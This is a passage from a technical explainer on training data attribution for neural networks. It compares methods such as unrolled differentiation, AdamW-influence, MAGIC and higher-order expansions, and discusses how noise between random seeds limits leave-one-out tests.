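The AdamW formula was better in every row. When the researchers trained the digit networks with SGD instead, the SGD formula was better. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, it scored 0.71 on the fully connected network, while the AdamW formula scored 0.05. So the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser, and there is little reason to use an SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW.

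The learning rate matters at least as much. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. The digit networks trained for 78 steps, so at a rate of 0.00001 a parameter could move only about 0.0008 from its random starting value. The high scores at that rate therefore come from networks that had barely begun to learn. The predictions were close to useless at 0.001, a common learning rate for Adam.

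The language models also trained for only 48 steps in the GPT-2 rows and 64 for Llama. Llama's learning rate was scheduled to warm up over 100 steps, so if the stated settings are right, the run ended before the rate reached the value in the table. No run in the table was close to the length of a full training run.

### Is the remaining error really first-order error?

Deng and colleagues split the error of the SGD formula into the part that the AdamW formula corrects, the part that comes from mispredicting the change in parameters, and a remainder. Once the formula matched the optimiser, nearly all the error left came from mispredicting the change in parameters. The remainder, which includes the curvature of the loss being measured, was consistently small, so using ∇m · d in place of the true change in the measurement added little error in these experiments.

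They attribute the mispredicted parameters to the first-order Taylor expansion, which is the straight line in ε. But their program only approximates the derivative. It replaces the Hessian with outer products of gradients, as data value embedding does. For most of the models, it also uses only a random selection of the parameters, because AdamW scales each parameter separately, which rules out ordinary random projection. For the language models, it averages the scores from ten such selections. The "Taylor" error is the distance between this approximate result and the true change, so it includes the error from both simplifications.

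The researchers' results show that something other than the Taylor expansion causes some of the error. As the learning rate approaches zero, later training barely changes the effect of a removal, so first-order error should vanish. Using outer products in place of the Hessian should also stop mattering, since the learning rate multiplies them. The SGD formula's correlation does rise to 0.97 for the fully connected network trained with SGD. For the convolutional network, though, it falls from 0.81 at a learning rate of 0.001 to about 0.6 at 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. The selection of parameters is a likely cause, since the researchers used it for the convolutional network. Rounding is another, because the true effects become extremely small.

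AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates when the batch was used near the end of training, but the ranking got worse the earlier the batch was used. Doubling the number of training sequences for GPT-2, and so the number of steps, cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001. The error recursion predicts this pattern, but a poor approximation of the Hessian would also produce it, since its errors also accumulate with every later step and grow with the learning rate.

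To find which examples have large errors without retraining, Deng and colleagues derive a proxy. For parameter i, it adds up over the steps

η_t [ ‖r_t‖² / √V̂_{t,i} + (H_t r_t)_i² / V̂_{t,i} ]

The proxy's first part stands for changing curvature and the second for Adam's response to squared gradients. Across the 4,992 training examples of each digit network, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the parameters. It therefore helps identify which predictions to distrust, but it can't give the size of an error because it uses ‖r_t‖² in place of the actual third derivatives and ignores how later steps amplify or shrink each contribution. Both parts grow with the square of the response, so ranking examples by the length of the response alone might work nearly as well.

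The researchers then used predictions over a limited number of steps to choose training data. At each update of the fully connected digit network, they scored 64 candidate examples by their predicted effect K steps later and trained on the best 32. Of the values tried, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger K captures more of an example's effect but gives prediction errors more time to grow, and a smaller learning rate delays the point at which those errors outweigh the extra information. Choosing data this way during training often did better than scoring everything over a full run and then retraining. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction error, because scores computed during training also reflect what the current model still has to learn.

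### Exact derivatives and smooth training

MAGIC avoids both of Deng and colleagues' simplifications, because its REPLAY backward pass computes the exact derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom compared its predictions with replayed runs in the image and language tests described earlier, which removed 1 per cent of the data. The linear datamodelling scores were high when each test case had its own exact backward pass.

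So a first-order prediction can be very accurate for a neural network. These results can't be compared directly with Deng and colleagues' correlations, though, because the tests remove different amounts of data. Removing 1 per cent of the data has a larger effect than removing one example from one update, and that effect is easier to distinguish from rounding error. Rank correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every subset. For example, if interactions raise the loss by an extra 0.01 whichever 1 per cent is removed, the rank correlation doesn't change.

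The changes that Engstrom and colleagues had to make for REPLAY suggest that the training procedure matters too. According to Gunn, the assumption that effects add up usually holds well only after significant changes to the learning algorithm. One of these changes is to the constant ν in Adam, which MAGIC and Gunn modify in similar ways.

The first step of training shows why ν matters. The corrected averages are M̂ = G and V̂ = G², so each parameter moves by η G / (|G| + ν). With the usual ν of 0.00000001, a gradient of 0.000001 gives a step of 0.99η. Suppose removing an example turns this gradient into −0.000001. The step becomes −0.99η, a change of −1.98η. The derivative predicts a change of only −0.02η, a hundred times too small, because the step barely depends on the gradient's size except near zero, where the gradient changes sign.

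Gunn raises ν to 0.001 and puts it inside the square root, which makes the first step η G / √(G² + 0.001). The same change in gradient now changes the step by −0.000063η, and the straight line predicts it almost exactly. But this is also a different optimiser, because standard Adam takes nearly full-sized steps for parameters with tiny gradients, whereas here the step is about 32η times the gradient, as in SGD with a larger learning rate.

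The high scores are good evidence that a developer who plans for attribution and accepts a smoother training procedure can predict the effect of removing a small random share of the data. They are weaker evidence about existing models, because someone who retrains such a model with a smoother optimiser gets accurate predictions about the new model, which may have learned from its data differently.

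### Correcting for repeated removals

One way to reduce first-order error is to add back some of what the derivative leaves out. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, concentrate on examples that training uses in several epochs. They argue that the method of Hara and colleagues treats each epoch's removal as independent and adds up the results. Their replacement, in the notation used here, is

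d_{t+1} ≈ (I − η_t H_t + (η_t / B) δ_t ∇²ℓ_k(θ_t)) d_t + (η_t / B) δ_t g_t

The new term subtracts example k's curvature from the batch's curvature whenever the replayed run leaves the example out. The result is the recursion from *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, which is exact for quadratic losses.

Whether this counts as a first-order or second-order method becomes clear from the second derivative of the parameters with respect to ε. Differentiating the update twice and writing q_t for the result gives

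q_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) q_t − η_t C_t[r_t, r_t] + 2 (η_t / B) δ_t ∇²ℓ_k(θ_t) r_t

where C_t[r_t, r_t] is the rate at which the batch Hessian changes along r_t, multiplied by r_t. A second-order prediction is θ_T + r_T + ½ q_T. The term with ∇²ℓ_k is what Shi and colleagues add. They leave out C_t, the change in curvature along the altered path. Their method therefore goes beyond first order but is not a complete second-order method, and for a network its error still grows with ε². Nor did Hara and colleagues make a mistake in adding up the epochs. Their sum is the exact derivative at ε = 0, and the interaction between removals is part of its first-order error.

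The experiments fit this explanation. With 400 training examples, the correction raised Kendall's tau as follows:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, before and after | Small network, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.972, 0.977 | 0.406, 0.422 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.909, 0.969 | 0.225, 0.263 |
| MNIST | 0.974, 0.985 | 0.401, 0.406 |

For logistic regression on the newsgroup posts, it removed about two thirds of the remaining shortfall. For the networks it changed little, and the improvement was much smaller than the variation in scores between runs. Most of the networks' error must come from something else, and changing curvature is the obvious candidate. The paper's largest average gain in tau, 38 per cent, comes from data with added noise. That average depends heavily on one dataset where tau more than doubled, from 0.05 to 0.11, but the ranking was still poor.

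The correction helped more when training was longer. Over 40 epochs on the newsgroup posts, the overlap between the predicted and true top tenth of examples for a network fell from 0.82 to below 0.7 without the correction, but stayed above 0.8 with it. The effect was less pronounced in the other settings. In a separate test on digits by Shi and colleagues, adding the correction to data value embedding raised the tau after 32 epochs from 0.67 to 0.70. The tau for TracIn, which has no step matrices, fell from 0.82 after four epochs to −0.15 after 32.

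Shi and colleagues also claim to prove that, for strongly convex losses, the uncorrected method's error falls as one over the number of steps, while their corrected method's error falls exponentially. The proofs don't establish this, because they treat the estimation error as the difference between the two runs. For example, the proof for the corrected method starts with an error equal to the example's first removed gradient, but the error at that point is zero because the estimate includes that gradient exactly.

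The four-point example contradicts the claimed rate for the uncorrected method. It satisfies the theorem's conditions over the range that training visits, with a batch of four, a curvature of 1 and gradients no larger than 4. The theorem would limit the error to 0.02 after 100 steps, but the actual error converges to 0.25. The corrected method is exact here but may not be for other convex losses. After long training, its estimate approaches the result of one Newton step from the old minimum towards the new one, and that step lands exactly on the new minimum only if the loss is quadratic.

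The correction also takes much more compute than the backward pass. Each removed example has its own step matrix, so the program can't score every example from one shared vector. Shi and colleagues compute a separate Hessian-vector product for each example at every step. To avoid some of this work, they suggest tracking only the final layer or applying the correction at random half the time.

### Higher derivatives in the removal weight

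Gunn's method can include every kind of interaction by calculating higher-order derivatives. The program stores a polynomial in ε for each number, instead of a value and one rate of change, and drops powers above a limit s. Adding and multiplying these polynomials gives the derivatives up to order s in a single forward pass. With fast multiplication, the computation grows roughly in proportion to s log s, so going from first to third order is practical.

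For the four-point example, this gives the final parameter as

θ_3(ε) = 0.875 − 0.75 ε − 0.1171875 ε² − 0.0078125 ε³

At ε = 1, the first-order prediction is 0.125, the second-order prediction is 0.0078 and the third-order prediction is exactly 0, the true value. The polynomial has no terms above third order because the removal weight enters only three updates of a quadratic loss. For a neural network, the expansion continues past third order, and the method works only if the higher-order terms become small.

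Gunn calls this condition stability. It limits the coefficients in the Taylor series of the final measurement as a function of all n removal weights. The terms of order r have n^r coefficients, whose overall size is the square root of the sum of their squares. For every positive number x, this size must be at most α(x)/x^r, where α describes how strongly the measurement reacts to changes in the weights. Individual parameters may change erratically as long as the measurement is stable.

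Under this condition, the error for d deletions is at most a chosen tolerance multiplied by α(4√d), except with a small probability that the user also chooses. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many random combinations of examples. Unlike the first-order prediction, this one can therefore be made as accurate as the user wants, provided α(4√d) is finite. For 18 deletions, this factor is α(17). The theorem doesn't give its size for any particular network, and the guarantee is of no practical use if it is enormous.

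To test the condition on microgpt, Gunn estimated the size of the terms up to order 100. They shrank faster than exponentially, roughly as 2^(−c·r^1.5), where r is the order and c is a positive constant. This is encouraging because it means α is finite for any number of deletions. But the model is tiny, and the test used the smoother training procedure. Gunn did not measure how the terms change with the size of the model or dataset.

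The noise from random combinations grows with the order. For 18 deletions, the bound on its standard deviation grows by a factor of about 8.5 with each order, not counting any decline in the size of the terms. Despite this noise, the higher orders were worth including in the test on the name "max". The third-order estimate from random combinations came closer to the truth than the exact third-order polynomial did, and Gunn attributes this to chance.

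Higher derivatives don't correct the prediction in the case with two valleys. The step that used the training example leaves θ at 0.0001 − 0.0002ε, so the run ends at 1 for any ε below one half and at −1 for any ε above it. Near ε = 0 the final parameter is flat, so a polynomial of moderate order fitted there also predicts a value of about 1 for complete removal (ε = 1). Detecting the jump requires a run with the training example at less than half its weight.

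## How well it predicts a newly trained model

A developer who retrains a model usually uses a new random seed, which determines the initial parameters, the batch order and other random choices. A new seed typically changes the model far more than leaving out one example does. Suppose the test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and leaving out example k raises it by 0.0001. If the original loss was 0.8, a perfect prediction for a run replayed with the same seed but without example k would be 0.8001. A run without the example that uses a new seed could easily give 0.79 or 0.81.

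Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of such a prediction into two parts:

(prediction − average result over seeds)² + variance of the results between seeds

A better attribution method can reduce the error in its estimate of the effect of removing data, but not the random variation between training runs. That variation doesn't depend on the training data, so even a perfect method looks poor when tested against a single newly trained model.

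*The FID Lottery* (2026) measured the sources of this variation in an image generator, using a standard score for image quality. When every random choice varied, the score's standard deviation between runs was 0.44. It was 0.34 when only the random noise in the training loss varied, 0.29 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.22 when only the data order varied. The study attributes the spread to these deliberate random choices, which a replayed run holds fixed, and not to rounding differences in the hardware.

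### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore change the target to a distribution. Training on a dataset D with random seeds produces a probability distribution over models, which they write μ_D, and removing example k gives another, μ_{D∖k}. The task is to predict the second distribution, or the distribution of some measurement under it, without retraining.

Unrolled differentiation does this one model at a time:

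1. Train many models on the full data, each with its own seed, and carry the response along in each run.
2. Add each model's response to its own final parameters, giving θ_T + r_T.
3. Compute the measurement for the original models and for the shifted ones, and compare the two sets of values.

The shifted models are approximate samples from μ_{D∖k}. Replaying a run with a randomly chosen seed produces a model trained without example k, apart from the empty place k leaves in some batches. So if the response predicts each replayed run well, the predictions together must resemble a collection of fresh runs, even though no prediction matches any particular fresh run.

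Averaging over seeds doesn't fix every failure of the derivative. Take the earlier loss with valleys at 1 and −1, with training starting at a random point between them. If removing an example shifts every starting point by −0.02, about 1 per cent of runs end in the other valley, and the average final parameter falls by 0.02. After 200 steps, the response is practically zero in almost every run. The average response over all possible starting points is still correct, but nearly all of it comes from enormous responses in fewer than one run in a million. A few hundred seeds would almost certainly include none of these runs, so the method would predict no change.

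### The leave-one-out test

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the method on the larger of their two networks that predict concrete strength, which trained for 580 steps of SGD with momentum. They removed single training examples, retrained, and compared the retrained network's output for one test input with the output that unrolled differentiation predicted.

For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. The researchers then averaged the outputs over many seeds for each removed example. These averages differed only slightly from one removed example to another, but with hundreds of seeds, their correlation with the predicted averages approached 90 per cent.

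They chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so the result doesn't depend on a retrained model and its original sharing the same starting point and batches. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", in response to earlier reports that attribution methods can't predict it.

This is good evidence that predictions can be accurate even when correlations in single runs are near zero. It is limited evidence of the method's general accuracy, because the test used a small network and a single test input. A correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted changes are the right size.

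### How many seeds it takes

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how noise between seeds lowers a correlation. Let ρ be the correlation between a method's predictions and the true averages. If the testers average R retrained models for each removal, they will observe about

ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the true averages between removals. The formula treats the predictions as fixed. This is reasonable here, because the same original models serve for every removed example and their differences largely cancel out of the comparison.

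The next table illustrates the correlation that a perfect method (ρ = 1) would appear to have; its values are not measurements. The first column gives √λ, the standard deviation between seeds divided by the standard deviation of the true effects.

| Spread between seeds, relative to the effects | Correlation with 1 seed | Correlation with 50 seeds | Seeds needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.32 | 0.92 | about 40 |
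| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.58 | about 430 |
| 30 times | 0.03 | 0.23 | about 3,800 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 0.07 | about 43,000 |

The second row resembles the concrete experiment, with almost no correlation for single runs and a correlation of about 0.9 after averaging over hundreds of seeds. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the ratio. Since one example's effect typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N, a dataset ten times as large needs about a hundred times as many seeds.

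Removing many examples at once makes the effects easier to see. When Vary and colleagues removed a random half of the data, their median estimates of λ were 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, 0.19 for a fine-tuned BERT model and 0.39 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. With five seeds per subset, a common choice, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.98 on the BERT task and 0.96 on the GPT-2 task.

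These figures also give a rough estimate of how many retrained models would be needed to measure the effect of removing a single example. If the effects of individual examples add up, the variance of the effect between random halves is N/4 times the variance between single removals, so λ is N/4 times larger for single examples. For the photographs, λ would be about 43,000, and reaching a correlation of 0.9 would take about 180,000 retrained models per removed image. For GPT-2, which had 4,656 training texts, reaching the same correlation would take about 1,900 retrained models per removed text.

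Vary and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed to score an attribution method by estimating the noise variance from as few as two seeds per subset and correcting the correlation for it. On the photographs, this left much less bias than averaging 20 seeds without the correction. The correction doesn't help measure the effect of any particular example, because the individual averages remain as noisy as before.

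Giving the runs with and without an example the same seed can also reduce noise. Matching the seeds doesn't change the average difference, again apart from the empty places in batches. If the results of matched runs have a correlation of 0.99, the experiment needs a hundredth as many seeds as with unmatched runs. The saving disappears if training amplifies the missing example's effect until matched runs differ as much as unrelated ones.

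*LoRIF* (2026) measured leave-one-out effects for GPT-2 trained on 1,024 texts. It removed 50 texts one at a time and repeated the experiment with 50 matched seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. Two compressed forms of the influence function had average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects. So attribution methods can detect average leave-one-out effects in a language model, though much less accurately than in the concrete experiment. The study didn't test unrolled differentiation, and its correlations don't separate the methods' errors from the noise that remains after 50 seeds.

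### Removing a tenth of the data

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also chose 20 random subsets, each containing 10 per cent of the data, and trained 50 models without each subset. They trained another 50 models on all the data and applied each attribution method to those. They did this for the concrete network and for a digit classifier trained for 1,560 steps.

Three quantities describe how the distribution of each measurement differs between the original and retrained models. Mean influence is the change in the average, and variance influence is the change in the variance. Wasserstein influence is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, the program sorts both, pairs the values in order and takes the root mean square of the differences.

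For example, suppose four models trained on all the data give outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four trained without a subset of it give 0, 2, 3 and 5. The mean is 2.5 in both cases, so the mean influence is zero. But the variance rises from 1.25 to 3.25, and the Wasserstein distance is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4), or about 0.71.

In an artificial regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with one another. A different example had the largest effect on the average prediction.

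The researchers define a distributional LDS for each kind of influence as the rank correlation between the subsets' predicted and actual influence. Using the mean gives the ordinary LDS. The choice of measure affected how the subsets ranked. In the concrete experiment, the 20 subsets' positions in the rankings by mean and by variance differed by a total of 129.7 places on average, out of a maximum of 200. Two random orderings would differ by about 133, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. For the digit classifier, the total was 106.3. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance were much closer, with totals of 27.4 and 32.2 in the two experiments.

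Of the methods compared, only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance. The others were influence functions computed with the exact Hessian, with a Hessian that ignores interactions between groups of parameters, and with EK-FAC.

The likely reason is that predicting the variance requires the right change for each model, not just the right average. If a_s is the predicted change in the measurement m_s for the model with seed s, the variance changes by

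2 Cov(m_s, a_s) + Var(a_s)

Adding the same amount to every model's output leaves the variance unchanged. If half the models output 1 and half output 3, lowering the first group by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 increases the variance from 1 to 2.25 without changing the mean. The response follows each model's own path through training, so it can predict changes that differ between models. The influence function uses only the end of each run and leaves out any displacement in flat directions.

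Part of the disagreement between the variance rankings may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 seeds has a standard error of about 20 per cent if the outputs are roughly normal. Twenty subsets are also a small sample for a rank correlation. Influence functions had some success at predicting variance in a separate experiment, where Mlodozeniec and colleagues used them to choose handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement, and retraining confirmed the reduction. Finding extreme cases is probably easier than ranking random subsets, whose effects on the variance may be similar.

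The prediction and the test also differ slightly. Removing a tenth of the data from a replayed run leaves the average batch a tenth empty, which acts like a 10 per cent lower learning rate. The retrained models took as many steps as the originals, presumably with full batches. To first order, correcting for this would multiply every subset's predicted effect on the mean by 10/9 and add the same constant to each. The correction wouldn't change the ranking by mean but could change the ranking by variance.

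### Which effect matters

Researchers disagree about what attribution should predict. Ilyas and Engstrom want it to predict the effect on the particular model being studied, because an average over other models may not explain, for instance, why this one gave a harmful answer. A training example could raise the measurement in half of all training runs and lower it by the same amount in the other half. Its average effect would be zero, yet it might have caused the harmful answer.

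When the target is the effect on a particular model, nothing random remains, so a method can in principle be exactly right. MAGIC comes close when training is smooth and little data is removed. A perfect method for particular models would also give the average effect, by averaging over seeds, but a method that predicts only the average can't recover the effect on one model. The averaging can take a lot of compute, though. With MAGIC, averaging over 50 seeds would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs for each measurement.

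Bae and colleagues instead define attribution as the effect on the measurement, averaged over the randomness of training. The case for averaging is strongest when a developer is choosing data for future models. The developer can't know how the next run's seed will affect the result, and an example that hurt the last model only because of where it fell in the batch order may be harmless next time. A general claim, such as that a certain kind of text teaches a model to refuse requests, also has to hold for more than one seed.

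In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show how much the order of training examples can matter. They trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the positions of two training images. Existing methods gave one of the images a high score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Panda and colleagues consider this inconsistency a fault because it makes the scores unreliable for cleaning up data. However, an example's effect on a particular model can depend on when it appeared, so the change in score is a fault only if the aim is to predict other runs, or if replaying the two runs shows that the effect did not change.

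They also argue that a developer may need to know more than the average effect. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect. The average effects are equal, but removing the first example is safer for a developer who will train once, and removing the second is better for one who will train many models and keep the best. Panda and colleagues propose measuring influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it.

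Most of this dispute goes away once the question is specific:

| Question | What to predict | Matching experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this model give this answer? | Effect on this model | Replayed run |
| Should the next training run include this source? | Average effect | Averages over fresh runs |
| Which data make results differ between runs? | Change in variance | Spread of fresh runs |
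| Which data should we drop if we train many models and keep the best? | Change in the best results | Best of many fresh runs |

Replaying a training run without someone's data can satisfy a request to delete that data. The resulting model is what the original would have been without the data, and it is also a model that training without the data could have produced.

Even the average effect of removal may not be the right guide to future training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have influenced a model most need not be the best ones to train it on next. For instance, a textbook may have had a large effect early in training, but the model may have little left to learn from it.

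### When only the final model is available

Many people who want to attribute a model's behaviour didn't train the model. Those who download a finished model usually have neither the original seed and batch order needed to replay the run nor the checkpoints needed for unrolled differentiation. Wei and colleagues argue that they then have to ask how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than what the example contributed. They use the further training described earlier as the standard for measuring this sensitivity.

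Further training is random too, because the order of the batches varies, so Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds. They subtracted a small multiple of the example's loss at every step instead of leaving the example out of its batch, which removes the noise caused by when the example appears. They compared the results with scores from existing attribution methods on four tabular datasets, photographs and short film reviews.

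The simplest method takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the measurement's gradient at the end of training. On several datasets, its predictions matched the results of further training well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more stable, but never matched as well as the simplest method did at its best. All the methods did much worse on the photographs and film reviews. Averaging over more seeds improved the agreement, mostly within the first 10 or 20 seeds.

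The fixed-curvature formula explains much of this pattern if T counts the steps of further training. Curvature hardly matters when T is small, and the influence function becomes accurate only when T is large. Wei and colleagues do not settle how much further training is right.

Scores from further training leave out what an example contributed early in the original run. They can also be high for a document that the model has never seen, so a high score is not evidence that the document was in the training data.
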